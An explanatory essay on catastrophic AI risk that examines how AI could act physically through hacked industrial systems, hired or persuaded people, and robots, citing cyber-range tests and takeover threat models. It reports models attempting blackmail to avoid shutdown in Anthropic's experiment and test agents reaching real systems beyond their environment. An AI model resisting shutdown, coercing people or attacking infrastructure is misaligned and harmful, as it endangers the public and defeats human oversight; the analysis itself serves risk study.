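# Robots, automated laboratories and the case for catastrophic AI risk

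## What it takes for software to act on the physical world

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems will harm a whole society or the human species, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. Most accounts end in a physical outcome, in which large numbers of people die or people permanently lose control of weapons, territory and industry. An AI system, however, is software. It consists of numbers on chips in a data centre, and it produces more numbers, which other programs turn into text, speech, images or computer code. Text on a screen cannot open a valve or carry a crate by itself. Any account of an AI catastrophe therefore has to explain how a program's output moves matter, on what scale, and for how long.

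Kyle Munkittrick put the doubt bluntly in *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, a Discover essay against the fear that machines will outstrip human intelligence and turn on their makers. He was answering Michael Anissimov, a writer who had listed things that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work) might do, such as removing the atmosphere. Munkittrick noticed that he found such scenarios hard to believe whenever the machine *did* anything. He argued that even an AI that had infected every computer on Earth would have no access to physical reality. Skynet, the military AI of the *Terminator* films, could attack only because people had connected it to the nuclear arsenal and given it robot soldiers.

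Munkittrick grants, for the sake of argument, a machine with superhuman intelligence and hostile aims, and disputes only the step from computation to physical effect. He makes two claims. The first is that software cannot reach the world outside the computer, which is false as stated, since software moves physical things every day. The second is that technology does not run without people, so an AI that wiped out humanity would cut off its own power supply, and a few gullible scientists could not give it an industry that runs entirely without human help. This claim is much harder to answer, and the example of a hacked power station does not answer it.

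### From a model's output to a physical effect

In *What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?*, Wood (2023) tried to identify the least that a dangerous program would need. It must be able to influence the real world, directly or through psychological pressure on people, and have direct or indirect access to mechanisms that can seriously harm them. It must also predict and counter people's responses, behave in ways they fail to anticipate, and act quickly or stealthily enough to do its damage before anyone switches it off. The list does not include robots. Wood deliberately wrote "software" rather than "AI" because nobody doubts that software exists or can do harm. His examples, neither of them an AI system or a robot, are Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges in Iran's nuclear enrichment plants speed up and destroy themselves, and WannaCry, malicious code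 that disabled hospital equipment around the world in 2017.

An AI model affects the physical world through the same few steps, whatever the effect. The model outputs a string of symbols. A program around the model interprets the string as a command or message and passes it to an intermediary, which may be a machine, a person, a laboratory or a robot. The intermediary contains or controls an actuator, a device that turns a signal into motion, force, heat or flow. If the intermediary is a person, muscles do this job. Often a sensor reading or written reply then goes back to the model, which can use it to correct its next step.

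Software can act on the physical world most directly through a machine that is already on a network. When someone asks a voice assistant to warm the living room, for example, the model sends a short command over the home network to the thermostat, a relay closes and the boiler fires. No person has to act after the request, but the boiler can do only what its manufacturer designed it to do.

A person is a far more versatile intermediary, but a less obedient one. A driver who follows a navigation program's directions turns the car because software told him to. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligent AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists paying, blackmailing, tricking and simply asking people as ways an AI could get such help. It gives the example of a language model that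 unintentionally brought hundreds of people out for a Halloween parade that did not exist. This is evidence that an AI can influence many people at once, but going to a parade is legal and takes only an evening, so the example tells us little about whether people would do dangerous or secret work.

Software can act on the physical world through laboratories because computers already control many of their instruments. In a large hospital, a doctor requests a blood test on a screen, and an analyser draws up the sample, adds the reagents and reports the result. In an automated research laboratory, machines carry out experiments from coded instructions, which an AI model can write. Human staff still restock supplies and clear blockages.

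A robot can turn a model's output directly into movement, including for everyday tasks such as delivering a parcel. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes models that take a plain request such as "tidy the kitchen" and produce the commands for moving about and handling objects. Many are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and return robot movements. Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embodied AI* that these networks control a robot much as a chatbot writes, by predicting the next symbol in a sequence, except that some of the symbols stand for actions.

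Software can also combine these routes. A model might persuade a person to connect a machine, or order a part that a courier delivers and a technician fits. Each added step lets the model do more, but it also gives the plan another way to fail. The person may refuse or tell someone, the machine may jam, or the supplier may ask what the order is for.

### Embodiment, leverage and borrowed machines

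Embodiment is an AI system's direct control of machines that sense and move things in the physical world. Physical leverage is how much the system can change in that world by any route, including through people. A robot vacuum cleaner is embodied but has almost no physical leverage. If a chatbot controls no machines but has a hundred million users, its leverage depends on what those users are willing to do.

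Writers on robot safety usually take acting on the physical world to mean having a body. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research laboratory for the safety of AI in robots and other machines, define "physical AI" as AI that acts directly on the world through at least one actuator and with some autonomy. They exclude systems that act through people. This is a sensible definition for a research field, since robots raise engineering problems that chatbots do not, but it is too narrow for an inquiry into catastrophe, because a catastrophe is just as harmful when an AI causes it through a person. Alt and his co-authors also go too far in saying that digital AI acts on the world only through human hands, since a thermostat can turn on the heating without them. The category is hard to delimit as well. A model that adjusts the pumps of a water plant has something like a body, though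 few people would call it a robot.

Embodiment lets an AI system act on the physical world without relying on people, who might refuse. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* calls embodiment a risk amplifier because it gives a misaligned or misused model direct causal access to the world. But an amplifier can only increase a risk that already exists, and the size of the increase depends on how much leverage the system already had through other channels.

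It also matters who keeps the machine running. A borrowed actuator is one that people own and maintain. They may lend it knowingly, as when a firm lets an AI system direct its warehouse, or an intruder may take it from them. An AI's own actuators would be machines that AI systems could power, repair and replace without human labour. Legal ownership has little bearing on this distinction. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines human allies who rent servers and land on behalf of AI systems, so that an AI "headquarters" would officially be human property and the authorities would struggle to spot it. Such a site is still borrowed as long as human electricians maintain its power supply. Stolen robots are borrowed as well. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a sufficiently capable AI could seize robot bodies by hacking or by deceiving their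 operators, it would still lack the factory that makes their spare parts.

In late 2026, AI systems can act on the physical world only through equipment that people supply. *One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans* argues from this that an AI with almost any goal would do well to keep people around, because they dominate the physical world and give an AI more infrastructure the more useful it is to them. The argument has force as long as AI systems depend on people in this way. It does not show that people could take advantage of that dependence. To do so, they would have to notice that something was wrong, agree about it, and accept the disruption of switching off machinery they rely on themselves.

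The Conversation's *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea* (2023) likewise argues that mass killing by AI depends largely on a human decision to grant it executive control. Munkittrick thought it took two very irrational choices to give Skynet the means to act physically. Companies have since made many smaller choices of the same kind, each for ordinary commercial reasons. According to *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety*, large general-purpose models are now part of the control loops of cars, drones, warehouse fleets and humanoid robots, and driverless cars carry paying passengers.

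### Mass casualties, takeover and extinction

Arguments about whether AI "could kill us all" tend to slide between outcomes that make very different physical demands.

A mass-casualty event kills a great many people but leaves most of humanity alive. For this to happen, something harmful has to reach a large number of people, or something they depend on has to stop. The act may take hours or weeks, even if people keep dying for longer. The number of people who must cooperate depends on the route. It may be none if software can reach the machinery by itself, or a small group if somebody has to make or carry something. Neither the AI system nor anything else has to keep working afterwards.

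Takeover means that AI systems gain power over humanity that humans can no longer reverse, whether or not anyone dies. Karnofsky calls this "defeat", by which he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, not merely manipulate or misinform them. To take over, AI systems must keep their computers running and prevent people from turning them off. This is a serious difficulty because, as Karnofsky concedes, much of the hardware may be in a few places that an army could attack. The AI systems must also maintain control for as long as anyone would undo it given the chance.

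The number of helpers is hardest to estimate here, because people who survive a takeover may also keep working. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* distinguishes the rapid destruction of humanity from a gradual process in which AI systems gain control of the future by accumulating power and resources. In a gradual takeover, millions of people might cooperate without being asked, just by doing their jobs. A sudden seizure of power resembles a coup, and coups have always needed soldiers who obey. Alt and colleagues estimate that a sufficiently automated military would cut the number of people who have to agree from thousands to a few at the top. They are writing about human plotters, but an AI attempting a coup would also depend on soldiers.

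In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, describes how he, an engineer and a mathematician looked for ways AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They considered only extinction, not catastrophe or the collapse of society, so every person would have to die, including those on remote islands and those who isolate themselves. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Detonating all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would be cataclysmic but would probably still leave survivors. The team did not rule out extinction, however. It judged engineered pandemics a plausible threat and calculated that a few hundred megatons of the most potent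 industrial greenhouse gases would make the planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the capacity to continue without people once society began to collapse. The last two are in tension because the AI would need human helpers early on but would have to finish without them, since they would be among the people it kills. The last requirement may be harder to meet for some threats than for others. Gases that stay in the air for centuries would keep warming the planet without further action, but someone or something would have to find scattered survivors. The study covered only three kinds of threat, so it doesn't show what others would require.

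These outcomes do not form a series in which each includes the one before. An AI could take over without anyone dying. It could also, in principle, cause extinction and then stop running without ever taking over.

### Acting once and acting every day

Much of the difference depends on how often the physical effect has to occur. Stuxnet had to make centrifuges fail, whereas a chip industry's equipment has to work every day, along with the power stations, water purification, chemical plants and mines behind it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies how AI may develop, has proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone for AI systems that could maintain and multiply themselves if every human were gone. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* she says such a population would need, among other things, factories, mines, chip plants and robots to operate them, and would have to repair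 whatever broke.

Simple probability shows the asymmetry. Suppose an attacker has *k* independent plans, each with probability *p* of working, and needs only one to succeed. The chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is about 92 per cent for fifty plans at 5 per cent each. A reader named Nikos Helios made much the same point in a comment under Wood's essay. He wrote that an AGI might launch fifty schemes at once and would not need to be good at predicting human countermoves, provided that people failed to stop one or two of them. Now suppose that an industrial system nobody can repair has probability *q* of getting through any given day without a crippling fault. Its chance of surviving *n* days is *q*^*n*. At 99 per cent a day, its chance of lasting a year is under 3 per cent.

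Both calculations make their conclusions look stronger than they are. Plans for an attack are seldom independent, since the discovery of one puts defenders on guard against the rest. Real factories keep running because technicians repair faults, so the second figure really measures the value of repair. But the calculations are right in direction, because an attacker can tolerate many failures, while an industrial operator can tolerate very few that it cannot fix.

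Whether the risk needs robots therefore depends on the outcome. For a mass-casualty event, the question is whether software can deliver one sufficiently harmful effect through a channel already open to it. For takeover, it is whether people would keep maintaining the machines of a power they wanted to be rid of, and what could replace those people if they refused. For extinction, somebody or something may have to act after the last human helper is dead. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* replies to sceptics who point out that computers have no arms or legs. It argues that by the time AI systems were in a position to win, the hard part would be automating the economy rather than killing people, because the systems would not want to inherit an economy that stopped when its workers died. This reasoning holds for an AI that means to outlive its victims, but one indifferent to its own survival would have no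 such reason to wait for that automation.

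## Attacks on machinery that is already connected

The most direct way for a program to affect the physical world is through machinery that is already connected to a network. Pumps, circuit breakers, furnaces and turbines move and heat matter on a far larger scale than any robot, and computers control much of this equipment. An AI system that broke into those computers would not need a body of its own or, at the moment of the attack, a human helper. The harm would depend on what the machinery can do and how quickly people can fix the problem.

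### How an industrial control system works

An industrial control system runs as a loop. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A controller, a small rugged computer near the machinery, compares the reading with a target engineers have set and signals an actuator to open a valve or start a pump. The sensor then measures the new level, and the loop repeats. Operators in a control room follow the process on screens and can change the targets or send commands themselves. Engineers call this equipment operational technology, to distinguish it from the information technology used in offices.

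Companies once kept their office networks separate from the controllers that run their machinery. They connected the two so that managers could see live production figures, suppliers could service equipment remotely, and one control room could run dozens of unstaffed sites. An intruder in the office network may therefore be able to reach the controllers. Many controllers carry out any correctly formed command, because their designers assumed that only trusted people could send one. The intruder can then make equipment act at the wrong moment and falsify what operators see on their screens, so that nobody intervenes while the damage is happening.

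Some safeguards do not depend on software. A relief valve opens when the pressure behind it is high enough, whatever signal the controller sends. Dangerous plants also have a separate safety system that stops the process when readings leave a permitted range. In 2017 intruders broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which might have let them cause an explosion. The controllers registered a fault and shut the plant down, and engineers investigating the shutdown found the intruders' malicious code.

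### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackouts

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, reached a control network with no internet connection because people carried it in on portable drives. During the attack, the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those in the plant. Iran replaced them within months.

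Hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and the US government has charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. In December 2015 they opened circuit breakers at about thirty substations, and some 225,000 customers lost power. Crews restored supply within about six hours by driving out and closing the breakers by hand. The attackers had also wrecked communications equipment, so the companies had to run parts of the network manually for months. In December 2016 an attack on one substation near Kyiv cut the city's electricity consumption by about a fifth for just over an hour. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the industrial security firm Dragos, later argued that the second attack was also meant to cause lasting damage to equipment but failed to do so. In 2023 the security firm Mandiant reported that the same group had caused another outage in Ukraine in October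 2022.

In all these cases the preparation took far longer than the attack. The 2015 intruders spent at least six months inside the Ukrainian companies' networks before attacking. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of a single plant and reportedly tested the worm on centrifuges of the same type. Every industrial site has its own layout and mix of old and new equipment, so an attack that works at one may have no effect at another. The need for such preparation has limited how many sites anyone could attack at once.

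### What AI systems can do

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether AI models can do such work on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack without human help. Its range The Last Ones represents a small company with weak defences. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete all 32 steps. It completed 22 on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

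A range called Cooling Tower is more relevant because it simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed on the range in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both ranges.

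The newest range, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a research company and contains no industrial plant. AISI gave it much stronger security than the earlier ranges and did not deliberately include a way in. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months building the range, and the models solved it the first time it was used. The run counts below for this range come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

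| Range | Model and date of report | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version), May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version), May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
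| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). But the conditions favoured the attacker. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Automated protection was running, but no human defenders were watching, and a setup error let the models start further inside than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, "perhaps likely",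 that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He also expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to gain comparable abilities during 2027.

OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The security firm Irregular, which tested the model for OpenAI, reported more limited abilities in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but none in the hardest class. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both assessments may be right, since many well-protected systems are not fully hardened.

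A test by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton bears most directly on physical effects. The firm built a model factory in an isolated laboratory in Virginia, with real controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. It told the AI models little beyond which parts of the network were in bounds. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight objectives and, in the last test, took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. Townsend's *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026) gives the same figure. The models mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, but much faster, and the need for such labour used to limit attackers to a few sites.

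The test has limits too. The models had to wait for human approval before any physical action. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) notes that some defences slowed or blocked them, and that on one run they could not remotely start a motor set to local control. Moving an arm is also much easier than making a chemical process fail in a particular way, which takes knowledge of the process as well as the network.

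Frenos, another security company, tested ten models on planning attacks against water and power systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the three best produced workable plans about nine times in ten, though models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* puts their rate of complete success at only 18 to 32 per cent. Frenos and Booz Allen both sell protection against such attacks, which is a reason to want independent replication. A botched attack can still do harm, because industrial equipment often handles unexpected commands badly and may stop.

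In 2026, AI agents under test also reached real systems outside their test environments. One was an open-source software project, described in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026). The physical attacks of that year look more conventional. Help Net Security's account of the Booz Allen test mentions attacks that disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, with flooding and loss of pressure, and one that took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI.

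### How long the damage would last

Physical isolation is the oldest defence. Attackers can't reach a controller with no link to any other network unless somebody carries malware in, as people did at the Iranian plant. Full isolation is rare, though, because maintenance staff bring in laptops and companies forget about old connections.

Manual control helped Ukraine more than any software did. It works where the equipment can still be operated by hand and the company still has people who know how. A utility that has automated its substations and cut its field staff is less able to fall back on manual control, and saving money on staff is one of the main reasons for automating.

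Repair takes longer if the attack breaks equipment or if many sites fail together. If *N* sites are out of action, each needs one crew for *t* days, and *c* crews are available, the last site comes back after roughly *Nt*/*c* days. In an invented example with 3,000 damaged sites, 300 crews and three days per site, that is 30 days. If AI removes the months of study that each site used to require, an attacker can raise *N* with little extra effort, while nobody can train new repair crews in a week. An attacker who remains in the network can also undo repairs, so crews may have to disconnect a site before they restore it.

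Large transformers are the hardest parts to replace. They weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers build most of them to order, and delivery can take two years or more. Utilities hold some spares that they can share, but too few to replace a large part of a national fleet. *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (POWER Magazine, 2026) says recovery from a cyberattack takes months, though Siemens Energy, an equipment maker with a commercial interest in the subject, contributed the article. Destroying a transformer through its controls is much harder than switching it off, because protective devices disconnect it when the current is abnormal. None of the Ukrainian attacks is known to have destroyed one.

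*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a deliberately extreme scenario in which malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. Even then, some areas have electricity again within a day, though others wait for weeks. The estimated economic loss ranges from $243 billion to about $1 trillion.

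### Deaths from a long blackout

Blackouts kill mostly indirectly. Medical devices and water pumps stop, people overheat or freeze, and generators used indoors poison people. In *Lights Out* (2012), Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the August 2003 blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City, where most people had power again within two days.

Puerto Rico offers the best evidence on a months-long blackout. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of its grid in September 2017, and some households waited almost a year for electricity. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about five months, or roughly one for every 1,100 inhabitants. A household survey by Nishant Kishore and colleagues gave an estimate of 4,645, with an uncertainty range from 793 to 8,498. Neither figure separates deaths caused by the blackout from deaths caused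 by the storm's other effects. But Puerto Rico received fuel, food and repair crews from outside, and a whole country without power would get much less help.

People in Washington also cite a far higher estimate, that a year without electricity would kill up to 90 per cent of Americans. It goes back to a 2008 congressional hearing on electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radiation from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can burn out electronics. A congressman cited the figure from a novel, and William Graham, who chaired the official commission on the subject, replied that it was in the right range, since the country might support about 30 million people as a rural economy. His estimate did not come from a model of a blackout, and it leaves out repair, rationing, migration and foreign aid. It also concerns a weapon that destroys equipment everywhere at once.

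The evidence therefore supports an estimate of thousands of deaths with some confidence. Millions could die if a large country lost power for many months, because modern cities cannot pump water or distribute food without it. But that figure depends on the assumption that repairs would fail, which no blackout so far has tested.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the only existing machines that could kill hundreds of millions of people in a day. As far as outsiders can tell, the nuclear powers keep launch systems separate from public networks and require several people to act before a weapon fires. Some of the equipment has also been too old to attack by ordinary means. Until 2019, a US system for sending orders to nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks.

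The people in the chain could still act on false information. In November 1979, screens at the US air-defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because training data had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles and stood the forces down within minutes. An AI that could falsify several sources at once would make such a check harder, but it would still have to persuade people who follow procedures written with false alarms in mind.

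### How a government might respond

The speed of recovery also depends on decisions that officials make before they know what has happened. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times from the spring of 2025. Officials, former officials and analysts played the members of the US National Security Council. In the opening scenario, a cyberattack on power and water systems, driverless cars and robots had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

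The players could not choose a response without knowing who the attacker was. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and would have wanted to prevent a move against Taiwan, but if an AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, so during a week of uncertainty they could have lost the chance to contain the agents or started a war with the wrong opponent.

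They also doubted that the government could switch off the affected machinery. Nobody had a list of which systems were in use or most vulnerable, private companies owned most of them, and foreign companies had made some of them. All four groups wanted backup systems for essential services. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would need to coordinate a response. In the two groups that discussed the role of the public, some players proposed that civilians destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for recovery.

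Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as the scenario assumed. This is useful evidence about preparation, but it doesn't show how likely such a spread is, because the designers wrote it into the scenario. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have since practised in similar sessions, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In those scenarios, criminals misused a fictional AI model for cyberattacks.

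### Mass casualties, takeover and extinction by this route

Software alone could cause a mass-casualty event. Industrial plants contain enough energy and poison to kill thousands of people, as a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, did in 1984 without any cyberattack. However, an attacker would have to defeat physical safeguards as well as digital ones, and no known cyberattack on industrial equipment has killed nearly as many people. A long blackout across a large country could kill more people than an attack on a single plant, but only if the damage occurred faster than crews could repair it. AI has already reduced the expertise and time needed to attack many sites, but there is much less evidence that it can cause lasting damage at any of them.

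Takeover is harder, because the machinery is more useful for making threats than for governing. An AI that threatened to cut off a country's power might win concessions, and confusion about its identity could give it more time. But people can pull cables, run equipment by hand and cut the power to data centres, and a general blackout would threaten the AI's own computers. Hackers can open a breaker from another continent, but that kind of access would not let an AI force technicians to come to work and maintain the equipment.

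Attacks on connected machinery could not cause human extinction on their own. Even if a blackout killed 90 per cent of Americans, some 30 million would survive, and about 700 million people elsewhere already live without electricity. Many of them could die if food exports, medicines and fuel were cut off, but subsistence farmers would go on growing food. A deception that led to nuclear war would kill far more people than a blackout, though probably not everyone, as the RAND team that studied extinction concluded.

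## Getting people to do the physical work

People can do far more kinds of work than connected machinery can, and they also maintain that machinery. An AI system that could reliably get people to work for it could do far more in the physical world than one that could only break into control rooms. It might pay people, deceive them about the purpose of a job, persuade them, threaten them, or manage the firm that employs them. Depending on the method, it would need money, a legal identity or secrecy, and people could still refuse, tell someone or quit.

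### Hiring strangers for small jobs

To pay strangers for work, an AI needs money, an account to pay from and a way to find workers. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, supplies the workers and handles the payments. An AI agent can post a task there, choose an applicant and release the money once the worker sends proof. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but these are only offers to work, and its home page doesn't list the number of completed tasks.

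There seems to have been little real trade. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed 303 listings from the site's first two weeks. About a third came through software interfaces, although a person may have been behind some of those. The median pay was $25. Requesters had filled between 0.8 and 2.4 per cent of the 12,049 places for workers, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined a larger set from 31 May, almost all of it from the same site; two rival sites were almost empty. Of the 779 listings that asked for actual work, nearly half required physical action, but more than half were already marked "cancelled". Only 72 were labelled as requested by an agent or bot, and these came from 20 account names.

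The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days looking for work on the site and earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. Every task he found was advertising for an AI start-up. When he hesitated over a $110 flower delivery, the agent offering it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

An employer that cannot visit the site also has to check whether the worker did the job. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37 per cent of listings asked for photographs and 31 per cent for proof of the worker's identity. These checks leave records that investigators could use later.

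Workers on such a site would be easy to deceive, because they see the task but not its purpose. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the site labelled the requester "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including every listing submitted through software. One listing, apparently from an AI agent, asked for someone to hand a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. The delivery may well have been harmless, but the courier would have had no way to check. Seven simple text filters picked out 51 abusive listings with one false alarm, so a site could block crude requests, but the filters would not catch a harmful task described innocently.

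Some people will also knowingly commit crimes for money. In 2024 Dylan Earl, a British man whom Russia's Wagner Group had recruited over the messaging app Telegram, arranged for others to set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. The recruiters did not have to enter Britain, and an AI could have sent the same messages. But police arrested Earl within weeks, and British courts jailed him and several accomplices.

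### How persuasive AI is

Persuasion requires only access to people who will listen, not money. The best evidence on it comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI and the University of Oxford with four experiments, 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a chat, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI model or a person who argued for it. The researchers did not tell them whether they were chatting with an AI or a person. The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

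| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

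In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Giving up part of a pound is a much smaller commitment than breaking the law for a stranger, and the participants had signed up for paid surveys. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Those who had been asked for donations did not give detectably more when they received another pound. A effect lasting a few hours is enough to get someone to run an errand, but to keep helpers committed for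 years, an AI would have to keep talking to each of them. It could do this for little money, but the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. Meanwhile, a helper with doubts can show the messages to a friend or the police.

### Threats

To coerce someone, an AI needs a damaging secret or some other leverage. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models control of email at a fictional company, including messages revealing that the executive about to shut them down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. The victim was fictional, so the experiment is evidence about what a model may attempt but doesn't show whether a real person would obey.

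Blackmail works better for forcing a single act than for forcing months of work. A victim might hand over a password to keep an affair quiet. But someone an AI forces to do skilled work for months can do it badly, confess the secret or go to the authorities, and has good reason to. Each new victim is also another person who knows the blackmailer exists.

### Working for an AI manager

Hiring people openly avoids most of these difficulties because nobody has to hide anything. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000 and a corporate credit card. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna chose the stock,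 advertised jobs and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. When one applicant remarked on the camera, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

Luna soon had two employees. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) says Luna did not tell them at the start of the interviews that an AI would be their only boss. Luna also failed to schedule anyone for opening day. At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, another agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers itself (Fortune, 2026).

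People will evidently take such jobs, but both agents relied on humans for legal standing. Andon Labs signed the shop's lease, helped with permits and is the legal employer of the workers, whose pay is guaranteed. The Stockholm agent had no BankID, the digital identity that many Swedish suppliers ask for. According to Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026), this raised the agent's costs, and the agent signed a three-year electricity contract without finding the cheapest supplier. An AI without a cooperative owner would need a front company or a stolen identity, and a bank or tax office might question either one.

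Luna was also a poor manager. After four months it was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. It had approved every request for time off, even when that meant closing the shop, and answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026) reports that it approved one employee's request to work a whole month without a day off, which local law forbids, and withdrew the approval only after humans intervened. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts only after the lab prompted it to look up its own attendance policy. Kaia Rivera, an employee, said she had to "boss the boss".

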